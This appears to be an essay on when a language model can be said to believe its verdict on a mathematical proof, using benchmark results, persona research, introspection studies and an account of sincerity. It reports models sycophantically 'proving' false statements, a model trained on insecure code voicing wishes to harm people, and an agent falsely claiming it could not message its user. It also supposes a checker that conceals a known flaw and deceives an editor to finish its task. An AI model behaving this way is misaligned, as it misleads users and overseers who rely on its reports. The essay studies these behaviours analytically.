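A coin toss would score 25% on this measure. A model that gave its usual verdict about 91.5% of the time on every proof would score roughly 77%. A model that always gave the same verdict on 69% of the proofs and tossed a coin on the other 31% would also score roughly 77%. We could say that the first model has a view of nearly every proof and sometimes slips, whereas the second has no view on almost a third of them.

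More runs would distinguish the two models. Over seven runs, the model that slips everywhere would be unanimous on about 54% of proofs, and the one that tosses coins on about 70%. Naik and colleagues tried up to seven runs with Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on another set of proofs, and describe the fall in unanimity as slow. A slow fall is closer to what we would expect from a model that is settled on most proofs and unsettled on a minority.

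Naik and colleagues combined twelve requests per proof, using eight different prompts, and passed a proof only if at least eight replies accepted it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's consistency on the same set from 76.8% to 92.0%, and its balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Repeating one prompt twelve times worked less well. When the model's replies about a proof were mixed, the number of votes to accept it stayed near the threshold and the overall verdict still flipped.

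In a separate experiment, they developed twelve prompts for finding errors. GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of these prompts. One prompt is an instruction to test each stated lemma on small cases. Another is a warning against concluding that whatever holds modulo each prime dividing n also holds modulo n, which can fail when a prime factor repeats. For example, it is a mistake to argue that a number divisible by 2 and 3 must be divisible by 12.

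The result shows that GPT-OSS-120B can produce the right objection to those proofs when told where to look, but it would be a stretch to conclude that it had believed they were wrong all along. A student who finds the fault in line 2 after the hint "Try small numbers" may well have believed the line a minute earlier. Naik and colleagues also kept refining the prompts until they caught the errors, and some prompts rejected many sound proofs too, up to 37.3% for the worst. They used another model, GPT-5 Mini, to label the errors and checked only 15 of its labels themselves.

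### Proofs that a program can check

Human graders can disagree about how large a gap a proof may have. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoid this problem by writing proofs in a small formal language for logic, so that a program can decide whether each step is valid. One task in their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 300 such proofs, half of them wrong and most under 50 lines long. The statements are built from letters such as A and B, so a model cannot pass by remembering a theorem. The model must say whether the proof is correct and, if not, identify the first error and its type.

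| Model | Verdict right | Verdict and first error right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |

The gap between the columns affects what we can say about a model. If it rejects the proof about 12 because "n² is not n·n", its verdict is right, but we have no grounds for saying it believes line 2 is false. GPT-4o's 51% is no better than guessing on a set in which half the proofs are wrong. The strongest models nearly always found the fault as well, which is much better evidence that their verdicts were based on the proof itself.

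Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that when models write their own proofs, they often include an inference that they would reject as faulty if shown it separately. This is common even among the best models. In our example, a model might use line 2 in its own proof, then answer "no" when asked whether a number that divides a product must divide one of the factors. One model, Mistral Magistral, even derived a contradiction from a statement C and commented on the same line that C was not available.

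So a line in a model's proof is weaker evidence of what the model believes than the model's answer to a direct question about that line. People's proofs contain slips too, but an author who notices one normally stops and fixes it, whereas Magistral carried on.

### Asking for a proof of something false

A request to prove a statement suggests that the statement is true, whereas asking whether a proof is correct leaves both answers open. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) contains 504 requests of the first kind, made from 2025 competition problems. GPT-5 Mini altered each problem so that it asked for a proof of something false but plausible, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad refined or discarded the results. One problem originally asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none.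 The counterpart in our case would be "Prove that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n".

The best of the ten models, GPT-5, supplied a "proof" for 29.0% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.2%. GPT-5 Mini sorted the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

Petrov and colleagues call these replies sycophantic. Strictly, sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence available to the model, but their category covers any reply that tries to prove the false statement without pointing out a problem. A model that sincerely believed the statement would give the same reply. The 29.0% therefore measures how often GPT-5 went along with a false statement for any reason, not how often it did so while believing the statement was false.

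More recent figures come from MathArena, a platform that keeps testing new models on mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes its BrokenArXiv test, which takes claims from the abstracts of new research papers, alters them to make them false, and asks models to prove them. The score is the share of false statements that a model does not claim to prove, so higher is better. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%.

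GPT-5.5 claimed a proof in 28.3% of cases on BrokenArXiv, almost the same as GPT-5's 29.0% on BrokenMath. The similar rates don't rule out progress between the two models, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as success. BrokenMath draws on school and undergraduate competitions, while BrokenArXiv uses current research. BrokenArXiv also gives credit to a model that only says it cannot find a proof, and such a model may have no opinion on whether the statement is false.

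The same platform used models to grade solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5.4 gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's 47.0%, the same totals as after human review. The reviewers were checking solutions that models had already graded, which may have raised the agreement. GPT-5.4 was evidently still a good judge of these proofs, yet it claimed to prove 62.3% of the false research statements. Some of that contrast must come from the harder mathematics, and some may come from the request, since a grader has to decide whether a proof works, while a prover has been told to produce one.

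### Four explanations of a wrong "correct"

At least four explanations could account for a model accepting the proof about 12, and each predicts different answers to further questions. It is best to ask each question in a fresh conversation, because the model's earlier answers would otherwise become part of its evidence.

The model may falsely believe that line 2 is true of all whole numbers. To test this, we can ask whether a number can divide a product without dividing either factor. A model that believes line 2 should begin by saying no. A model that knows line 2 is false in general can answer that 12 divides 3·4 but neither 3 nor 4. The first answer is the strongest evidence of what the model believed, because a model that searches for a counterexample may find one and change its mind.

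BrokenMath suggests that ignorance accounts for many failures. On its proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 47.7% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original problem, but 21.5% when it had solved it. Ignorance does not explain the 21.5%, and a model can fail to see that a statement is false without believing it. The pattern also does not hold for every model. The rates for GPT-OSS-120B were 43.2% and 42.4%, so being able to solve the original problem hardly helped it.

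The model may have no settled belief about the proof and might reject it next time. This is the easiest explanation to test, by repeating the original message word for word in fresh conversations. If the verdicts are mixed, a single "correct" is weak evidence of what the model believes.

Qwen3-4B, the one small model for which BrokenMath gives enough information, failed on largely the same problems each time, so chance does not explain most of its failures. With one attempt at each false statement, it tried to prove 55.6% of them. If every attempt on every problem had carried that same risk, it would have failed all four attempts on only about 10% of the problems (0.556⁴). It actually failed all four on close to 43%.

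The model may believe that line 2 is false but not say so, because the user seems to want it to agree. She might have written, "I'm really pleased with this proof. It's right, isn't it?" This can be tested by giving the model the same task with a neutral question, such as "Is this proof correct?" If its verdict regularly changes to "incorrect", her wish for agreement probably caused the earlier one. Writing "I think there's a mistake here" would be a poor test, because it invites agreement with the opposite view. The version with 7 can be used as a check, because a model that is judging the proof should accept that version under the neutral wording.

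A desire to please someone with a firm opinion cannot fully explain the false proofs in BrokenMath. In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues made it appear that the model had proposed the false theorem itself, then asked it for a proof. The user had expressed no opinion, yet the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. The request still presupposed that a proof existed, and the model may have been sticking to what it had apparently already said. A model can withhold a belief in this way without aiming to mislead.

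The model may instead have read the message as a request to complete the proof. The variant with 10 is the most useful test of this, because its conclusion is true and a sound proof exists. A model that takes this to be its task is likely to supply the argument from 2 and 5 and then approve the result, whereas a model that believes line 2 doesn't need that argument and can just repeat the line. With 12, the same repair fails, so the model has to either notice the problem or cover it up with the bad inference from 2 and 3.

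The standard BrokenMath prompt begins by telling the model to write a proof. When Petrov and colleagues added an instruction to say so if the statement was unprovable, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.1 points, to about 36%. The added instruction contained no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to avoid many of these mistakes. The instruction may have worked by removing pressure to agree, since it also told the model that disagreement was welcome. But the improvements came mainly from replies in which the model proved the original, true theorem without telling the user that her version was false. This favours the explanation that the model had written false proofs because it was told to write a proof.

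The table sets out what to expect if only one explanation is at work.

| Explanation | Same message again | Neutral wording | Request for a counterexample to line 2 | Variant with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Nearly always "correct" | "Correct" | Says there is none | Passes it and relies on line 2 |
| No settled belief | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Unreported belief | Nearly always "correct" | "Incorrect" | Gives one, such as 3·4 | Rejects it once the pressure is gone |
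| Different task | Nearly always "correct" | "Correct" if it still reads the task as completion | Gives one | Adds the argument from 2 and 5 |

Real cases will often be mixed. A model may agree with the user because it has only a weak grasp of line 2, as an unsure student does. Asking the model how confident it is does not settle the matter either. In BrokenMath, two Qwen models reported more confidence when they were "proving" falsehoods than when they were not, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to report less, and GPT-OSS-120B reported about the same. We would expect a model that doubted its own proof to report lower confidence, but the difference was too small to identify individual cases reliably.

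### People who check proofs

Mathematicians miss errors too, sometimes for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and it was accepted until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. The theorem turned out to be true, so Kempe's readers, like someone who passes the proof about 10, had accepted a flawed proof of a true statement. Nobody doubts that those readers believed the proof was correct.

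In a post called *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes missing a false claim when he read through a document written by a language model. An AI system called Logos then refuted the claim with an explicit counterexample, which he found much more powerful than a remark that the argument was hard to follow. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a trained reader can overlook a false statement even when nobody has pressed him to agree. The "right" answers in the olympiad tests are also the judgements of human graders, so a few of the models' recorded mistakes may be the graders'.

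Deference can be just as hard to tell from belief when a person checks the proof. When Selden and Selden interviewed students about the theorem on multiples of 3, the number who rejected the bad argument rose from four to six out of eight. The students had reread the argument by then, but their own teacher had also been prompting them, and some may have picked up what the teacher thought. Similarly, a referee who approves a lemma because its author is famous may have no opinion about the proof. We would find out much as we would with the model, by asking her to explain the step or by showing her the same argument without the author's name.

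Kempe's readers would have defended his argument, used it and given it up when Heawood showed them the flaw. If a model gives a wrong verdict on a proof and treats that verdict in a similar way, it is fair to say the model believes it.

### How stable a verdict has to be

If someone tells us that a model believes the proof about 12 is wrong, we expect the model to reject the proof next time. Three rejections in a row are weak evidence, since a model that rejected the proof only 37% of the time would still reject it three times in a row about 5% of the time. Thirty rejections in a row are much stronger evidence, since even a model that rejected the proof 90% of the time would reject it 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time.

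In everyday use, it is reasonable to say that a model believes a proof fails if it rejects the proof at least 90% of the time under neutral wording. No benchmark supplies this threshold, but a listener who relied on the word "believes" would then be wrong about the model's verdict at most one time in ten. If the model rejects the proof only 60% of the time, "it usually rejects this proof" is more accurate and just as short. We also can't simply read the 60% as the model's degree of confidence, because a mathematician who is 60% sure that a proof fails says that she is unsure instead of switching between verdicts.

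Repeating a verdict is not enough to show belief, since the program that prints "incorrect" does that too. The model also has to accept the version with 7, and its verdicts on the flawed versions should stay the same when the wording changes but the evidence and the grading standard do not. Its reasons should stay the same too. If it rejects the proof 30 times but blames line 1 in half the replies and line 2 in the rest, we can say that it believes the proof is wrong, but not that it believes line 2 is false.

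A model that changes its verdict under pressure may still believe its original one. Suppose that in 30 neutral conversations a model always rejects the proof about 12, identifies line 2 as the error and accepts the version with 7, but then tells a proud user that her proof about 12 is correct. The neutral answers give us good reason to say that it believes the proof is wrong and has not told her. If it had rejected the proof in only 18 of those conversations and accepted it in the other 12, we would have no such reason, because its answer to her might come from the same inconsistency.

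## Where the comparison with a person breaks down

When a mathematician says that the proof about 12 is wrong, we expect her to reject it again. We also assume that one person holds this view, that she will still hold it next week, that she can report it accurately, and that she will answer for it if she is mistaken. A model that has rejected the proof in thirty out of thirty conversations will very probably reject it in the next one. But the other assumptions need separate evidence, and some of them are false for models.

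### One network and many conversations

Suppose two users give the model the proof about 10,403 at the same moment. In one conversation, the model finds that 10,403 = 101·103 and answers "incorrect". In the other, it stops dividing at 97 and answers "correct". If one mathematician gave both answers, we would say that she had changed her mind or had no settled view. If two mathematicians gave them, we would say that they disagreed. To choose between these descriptions for the model, we have to decide what the believer is.

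*This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions six ways to think of an AI's self: as the network's weights, a single instance, the collective of instances, a lineage of models, a character, or a whole system with its surrounding software. Chalmers asks what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he is looking for something that really processes the user's messages, lasts through the conversation, has coherent beliefs and desires (or quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires), has the ones it appears to have, and forms a single system.

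The trained network does badly by these standards. It behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it, and it doesn't change during a conversation. If a user points out that an earlier line restricts n to multiples of 4, and the model then accepts a conclusion it had rejected, whatever holds the view has changed, but the weights are the same as before.

The hardware is not a good candidate for the thing that believes, either. A server in New York may handle the user's first message, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, while each also handles many other conversations. This leaves the instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whichever machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post, compares the instance to an online shopping cart, which is real and remains a single cart even though computers around the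 world may store and update it.

A provider can switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length, and Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing. He therefore identifies it with a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation so far from the one before. Congdon quotes him as calling this handover roughly a "memory" relation. Chalmers compares separate conversations to the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one self at work and another at home, in the same body. Two conversations likewise share a network but not their memories. On this account, the two verdicts on 10,403 come from two believers who disagree, and neither has contradicted itself.

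Congdon objects that one could alternate between two companies' models, token by token, and probably still get a coherent reply. A coherent conversation is therefore poor evidence that a single thing produced it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects both the thread and the instance. He argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next, and that this is far too little to make a lasting individual. He calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion.

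Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks how the network uses its earlier work. The network stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and later steps draw on these as well as on the words. By their count, when the model Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This count measures only the amount of information passed along, but some of that information resembles a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before it started the next line. The line ended in "rabbit", but nobody could have told from the transcript that the representation was already active.

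If another model took over halfway through the rhyming line, it would have to rebuild everything from the words so far and might aim for a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore say that a conversation with two models contains two minds, whereas Chalmers counts one thread. The choice makes little difference for our proof, because if the switch came after "The trouble with line 2 is", a competent second model might finish the sentence differently but would still find line 2 false.

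### The Assistant as a character

The believer might also be a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They and others at Anthropic find it useful, though they don't claim to have originated it. A network that learns to predict human text has to predict what many kinds of people would write, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Further training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. On this view, the network is like an author, and the belief that line 2 is false belongs to the Assistant.

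Some of the evidence comes from training that had surprisingly wide effects. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. On the persona view, training makes the Assistant more like whichever writer the examples suggest, and security holes suggest a malicious or careless writer if nobody asked for them but an obliging one if the prompt did. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories about contrasting characters behaved like the character who most resembled an assistant, even in their first reply.

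Other evidence comes from the network's activations, where one direction separates the Assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons. The same direction exists before the further training begins, when it marks helpful human characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that if a model has a "self" at all, it is mainly the Assistant.

The view has trouble explaining some behaviour that doesn't look like any character's. When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant both as someone who says "no" to simple arithmetic questions and as someone who knows arithmetic. That may be right, but if we explain every unhuman mistake as a bad performance of a human-like character,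 hardly any mistake can be evidence against the view.

The Assistant's preferences also appear in text the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. In continuing the message, the model gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the dice problem and 1% to the other. Before its further training, the network typically gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is. The network could have aims of its own, or it could be a neutral engine whose only agents are the characters.

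Whether a model believes what its character believes depends on how deeply the character changes the model. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas, which are stable profiles that affect nearly everything the model does, from roles that it plays on top of them. They cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues, in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. Training on insecure code altered those representations more broadly. If a user asks the model to play a schoolboy who trusts line 2, we would therefore expect a good probe to still give "false" for that line, because the model is only acting out the schoolboy's belief.

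A persona can also change during a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin experimented with a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had gradually come to present itself as a conscious being. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then edited the stored activations for its earlier replies, moving them towards the Assistant persona without changing the words, and it called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment covered only one model and one conversation, but it is further evidence that more than the transcript carries over from one reply to the next.

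The candidates give different accounts of the two verdicts on 10,403.

| Candidate | What the opposite verdicts mean | What happens when the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | One believer with no settled view | It stays the same |
| Instance | Two believers who disagree | It stops, though the same model can rebuild its state from the transcript |
| Thread | Two believers who disagree | It stops, but another model can also continue it |
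| Persona within one conversation | Two believers who disagree | It stops, or earlier if the persona changes |
| Persona across conversations | One believer with no settled view | It remains available in other conversations |

We can give different answers for different purposes. The verdict on a particular proof depends on what happened in one conversation, so it makes sense to attribute it to the instance. But if, in practically every conversation, the model outputs the claim that a rule like line 2 needs a prime, we can attribute that belief to the model in its usual persona, much as we attribute a standing belief to a person who is thinking about something else.

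Whichever candidate we choose, agreement between instances is weaker evidence than agreement between people. If three mathematicians each miss a flaw 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. Three instances with the same individual error rate share the same weights, so if the network lacks the relevant knowledge, they may all miss the flaw together. The chance that all three miss it could then be as high as 10%. The small Qwen model behaved much like this, failing on largely the same false theorems at every attempt.

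### After the conversation ends

A mathematician who learns from a colleague that line 2 needs a prime will usually remember it. If a user convinces a model of this, the correction affects only the replies in that conversation. The model's weights don't change, so the next user gets the uncorrected model. Developers may later train on the exchange, but that is a separate process. It is therefore usually wrong to say that the model has changed its mind, although the instance in that conversation has.

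The standing belief, if the model has one, exists before the conversation and remains after it. The model loses everything specific to the case, such as the judgement that this student's proof fails because of line 2. If the user reopens the conversation the next day, the program feeds the transcript back into the network. If the model is the same, the network repeats the same calculations, which restores almost exactly the same internal states. A person who rereads her old notes doesn't recover her earlier state of mind so precisely.

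Some assistants save notes from earlier conversations and add them to the text the model receives in later ones. The later instance gets the sentence without the state that produced it. Suppose the note reads "User's proof about 12 was wrong." A later instance can repeat the verdict without having any reason for it, just as a person could after finding the note in a colleague's file. If the note adds "because 12 is not prime", the instance can use the reason, but it may still have to work out the counterexample again. If the first instance was mistaken, the note passes the mistake on. To test whether the later instance holds the belief or is only repeating the note, we can ask it for a counterexample, or give it a note with the wrong verdict and see whether it objects.

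Stored text doesn't guarantee that the model will treat an earlier view as its own, either. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an assistant called Paul that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. After repeated automated messages checking that it was active, it stopped answering as Paul, referred to Paul as someone else, and claimed it could not message its user. Later experiments removed the system-level information that anchored the persona. Without this anchor, agents could sometimes hold an apparently normal conversation while identifying themselves as the underlying software. After such a conversation, only 1 of 18 agents without the anchor still spoke as the assigned persona, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept it.

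An agent with stored memories could have its own verdict in its history as "Paul rejected the proof" and report it as someone else's opinion. We would find it very strange if a mathematician read her own marking and attributed it to a colleague. For such an agent, it is worth asking both what the record contains and whether the agent still acts on it.

### What a model can report about itself

A person asked whether she believes line 2 usually answers by examining line 2 rather than her own mind. A model can do the same, so "I believe line 2 is false" requires little self-knowledge and is about as trustworthy as the model's direct verdict on the line. But the model needs some access to its earlier states to report accurately, "I had doubts about line 3 before I wrote anything."

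It is hard to test whether a model has access to its own internal states, because models learn from human text how people describe their thoughts and can produce similar descriptions that don't correspond to any internal state. Researchers therefore find the pattern of activations that represents a concept, add it to the network's activations during an unrelated task, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Since they know what they added, they can check the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from tests like this that models can answer questions about their internal states accurately in some circumstances, but leaves open how far this holds under natural conditions.

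*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts only cases where a model reports a planted concept more often than it reports one when there is none, because a model that always reported one would detect every planted concept. It also separates detecting a concept from naming it, since a planted concept may simply make its own name a likely word. Whether a model notices a planted concept depends a good deal on the concept. Of 500 concepts, 242 were detected at least 32% of the time, and the rest less often.

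A model's default answer can also hide what it can detect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the model's most likely reply was "no" whether or not the researchers had planted a concept, although its intermediate layers carried signs of the planted concept. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the detection rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

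If a model misses many planted concepts but rarely raises a false alarm, its "yes" is much more informative than its "no". Suppose it detects 40% of planted concepts and raises a false alarm 2% of the time, and that the researchers plant a concept in half the trials. After a "yes", the chance that they planted one is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%. After a "no", it is still 0.60/(0.60 + 0.98), or about 38%. If self-reports about proof checking worked similarly, "I noticed a problem with line 3" would be worth following up, but "nothing bothered me" would be weak evidence that the model had no doubts. However, a planted concept is an artificial disturbance, and no one has shown that models detect their own doubts about a line equally well.

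Whether a model's stated confidence matches its other behaviour is a separate question from whether it matches the facts. In the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, stated probabilities predicted the models' bets and decisions well. A model whose statements and actions agree can still be overconfident. The two Qwen models that reported more confidence while "proving" false theorems had a worse problem, because their confidence was higher where it should have been lower.

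A checker is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 90% of the proofs for which it reports 90%. If a checker reports 95% on each of 100 proofs and gets 80 right, its confidence is 15 points too high, though a user who knows this can correct for it. A checker that reports 80% every time and is right 80% of the time is calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which verdicts to check. If it was right on 95% of the easier half of the proofs and 65% of the harder half, reporting those two figures instead would be more useful. Calibration also doesn't show self-knowledge, since a checker could arrive at these figures by judging how hard each proof looks.

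### What "I am sure" commits a model to

A mathematician who tells an author "I am sure line 2 is wrong" is reporting how confident she is, but she also owes the author a reason and should withdraw the claim if someone refutes it. If she is wrong, she is likely to be embarrassed, her colleagues will trust her a little less, and she will probably be more careful next time. All of this gives her a motive not to make the claim lightly.

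A model can give reasons for a claim and withdraw it, and it often does both readily. But it doesn't face the other consequences of a mistake that a person would. The instance that made the mistake ends with the conversation, and the next one will write "I am sure" just as easily. People can still lose trust in the product, and its developers can retrain it, but then the developers are the ones responding to the error.

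In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that language models are not cooperative speakers. Cooperative speakers respect the people they talk to by caring about getting things right for them, and we owe respect in return to anyone who respects us in this way. We don't owe it to language models, so they can't be cooperative speakers. This argument will persuade only those who already agree that we owe models no such respect. It also doesn't show that models lack beliefs, because an examiner who cares nothing for the candidates can still believe that line 2 is false. But the conclusion is a useful warning against reading too much into a model's "I am sure". From a considerate colleague, those words suggest that she has taken extra care because we are relying on her, but a model's use of them is no evidence of such care.

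Responsibility has to lie with people. A teacher who fails a student because "the model was sure" has made the decision herself, and the company that sold her the checker may share the blame if it exaggerated the checker's reliability. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) cites Jessica Dai's argument that treating AI as a moral agent like a person makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the harm it does.

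"I am sure" also suggests felt conviction. On the persona view, models use the phrase simply because the people whose writing they learned from used it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has explained why humans crave sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Neither model had the body it described. These examples show that a model's saying it is sure is poor evidence of a feeling, though they don't prove that it feels nothing. If belief requires felt conviction, the phrase therefore can't settle whether the model believes anything.

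### Choosing the words

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026), warns that people are bad at noticing when they have slipped from talking as if a machine had a mind to projecting one onto it. She sees McCarthy's uses of mental words as mostly harmless aids to debugging, where nobody was likely to mistake the program for a person. She contrasts them with the case of a suicidal user whose chatbot writes as if it fully understood the situation. Assuming that it does may not be in that user's interest.

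Hullman also finds it unscientific to declare that only humans have beliefs. Nobody observes a person's "real" beliefs directly either, so decision theorists use the probabilities that a person gives when asked. She recommends more careful wording, such as "fake reasoning", "so-called reasoning" or "human story", for the text that a model writes before its answer. "Fake" overcorrects, because it is wrong wherever the verdict depends on the written steps, whereas "written reasoning" is neutral.

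Ibrahim and Cheng tried to measure how common such language is in research. Their method hides the name of the system in a sentence and uses a smaller language model to guess what belongs there. The score is

log [P(he or she) / P(it)],

and an abstract counts as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scores above zero. If the hidden words in "___ believes the proof is wrong" have a 6% chance of being "he" or "she" and a 3% chance of being "it", the score is log 2, which is positive. In computational linguistics, the share of such abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. For more recent papers about language models, the text reports a rise from over 40% to 48% between January 2023 and December 2024, but the accompanying chart stops at 30%, so the trend is safer to rely on than the level. The score also can't distinguish a misleading "believes" from a useful one.

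Ibrahim and Cheng are mainly concerned with the assumptions behind mental words. They identify five: that human-like methods are best for training models, that safe models must reason about human values, that tests made for people suit models, that human-like behaviour should be judged like a person's and credited with intentions, and that talking to a model is like talking to a person. If we call a model sycophantic for wrongly answering "correct", for example, we may try to fix this by telling it to be more independent, and overlook that the prompt asked for a proof and left no room to say that none existed. They think mental words have often helped researchers and don't want to abolish them, but they want researchers to look for other descriptions as well.

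Avoiding the words altogether has drawbacks. Without them, "it thinks the rule in line 2 needs a prime" becomes something like "Given a proof that applies this rule to a divisor with more than one prime factor, counting repeats, the network gives a high probability to replies that object to the rule, and given the same proof with a prime divisor, it does not." Even this longer version leaves out bets, marks and computer code, each of which would need another clause. Someone who used only descriptions of this kind might also miss predictions. If developers rewarded a checker for passing bad proofs, a narrow description would lead us to expect it to pass more proofs. On the persona view, the checker might also become careless or dishonest elsewhere, though this would be less likely if the training prompts had asked it to play a lenient marker. Researchers discovered the effect of insecure code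 by accident, so the persona view explained that result only afterwards, but we can use it to decide what to test next.

In practice, we can keep using mental words if we claim only what we have tested. For example, a single reply can support "In this conversation, the model rejected the proof and blamed line 2", but not "The model knows the proof is wrong." If the model does the same in at least 27 of 30 fresh conversations with neutral wording, and accepts the version of the proof with 7, we can say "The model believes line 2 is false." "Knows" would also require a good enough basis for the belief.

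A user who says "It realised the proof fails when it tried n = 6" is describing a process she hasn't tested. She can say "It gave n = 6 as a counterexample and then rejected the proof." The first claim becomes fair if removing or altering the n = 6 step changes the model's verdict.

Saying "It's sure, so there's no need to check" treats the model's statement that it is sure as a guarantee that its verdict is right. Suppose the user has a record of 50 similar proofs on which the model wrote that it was sure, and its verdict was right on 46 of them. She can then say "It wrote that it was sure, and when it has written that about proofs like this one, it has been right 92% of the time." With only 50 cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 98%, so if a student's degree depends on the result, she should check the proof herself.

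## Why deliberate deception is set aside

A model's good record on past proofs does not make its next verdict reliable if it has a reason to mislead the user this time. So far, when a model has written that line 2 fails, we have mostly assumed that it believes this. This is the sincerity assumption, that a system believes what it asserts unless we have reason to ascribe to it an aim to mislead.

The assumption is a version of McCarthy's standard for machines that communicate. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he wants a machine's assertions to count among its beliefs unless we are also ascribing to it "a goal or subgoal that involves lying". He is most satisfied when the machine's communications also further the goals we ascribe to it. If a model aims to grade proofs correctly and believes line 2 is false, answering "incorrect" furthers its goal. If it answers "correct", we have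 to revise either the belief or the goal we ascribed, and under his preference for economy we should not invent a goal of lying to explain one odd verdict.

The word "subgoal" matters because most liars lie to achieve something else. Suppose a company uses a model as one step in an automated system for publishing proofs, and instructs it to get each proof accepted. The model finds the fault in line 2 but reports "correct", and the proof is accepted. It misleads the editor only as a means of finishing the job. McCarthy asks when we could legitimately say that a machine knows I want a reservation to Boston and could give me one, but won't. Here we want to say that the checker knows line 2 is false and could tell the editor, but won't, which requires us to ascribe to it a belief that its report contradicts.

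### Why belief comes first

Deceiving someone, in the sense used here, means asserting something you don't believe in order to make them believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying in nearly the same way and points out that a model with no beliefs could not lie. We therefore can't say whether the checker lied about line 2 until we know what it would be for it to believe that line 2 is false. But we can explain what a mathematician believes about line 2 without mentioning lies.

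Definitions don't settle which cases to investigate first, though. A better reason to start with sincere cases is that any assertion is compatible with any belief, given a suitable aim to mislead. Suppose a model rejects the proofs for 12 and 18 and gives n = 6 as a counterexample. It may believe line 2 is false, or it may believe line 2 is true and want to hide this. If we presume nothing about sincerity, the second explanation fits every sentence the model could write. To rule it out, we would have to look at the model's code, marks and bets.

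In ordinary cases, a person's inferences and actions agree with what she says. A mathematician objects to line 2, doesn't use the theorem in her own work and infers that the proof for 18 fails too. Her belief that line 2 is false explains all three. The word "believes" is useful because such cases are common. If people's assertions, inferences and actions usually conflicted, hearing that someone believed line 2 was false would tell us very little about what to expect of her.

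Lies also depend on sincere cases in practice, because a lie works only if the listener expects the words to mean what they usually mean. If a checker answered "correct" for every unsound proof and "incorrect" for every sound one, its users would soon learn to read "correct" as "unsound" and would no longer be misled.

A liar therefore still has beliefs, but its words are poor evidence of them. The checker that hides the fault in line 2 may even use its belief more than a sincere one would. If the editor asks it to test the claim on an example, it has to avoid n = 6 and offer something like n = 24, for which the claim holds. An observer who knew both its belief and its aim could predict which examples it would avoid. So we don't need a special kind of belief for liars, and we can leave them out while we settle the criteria without losing anything from the account of belief.

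### False verdicts that are not lies

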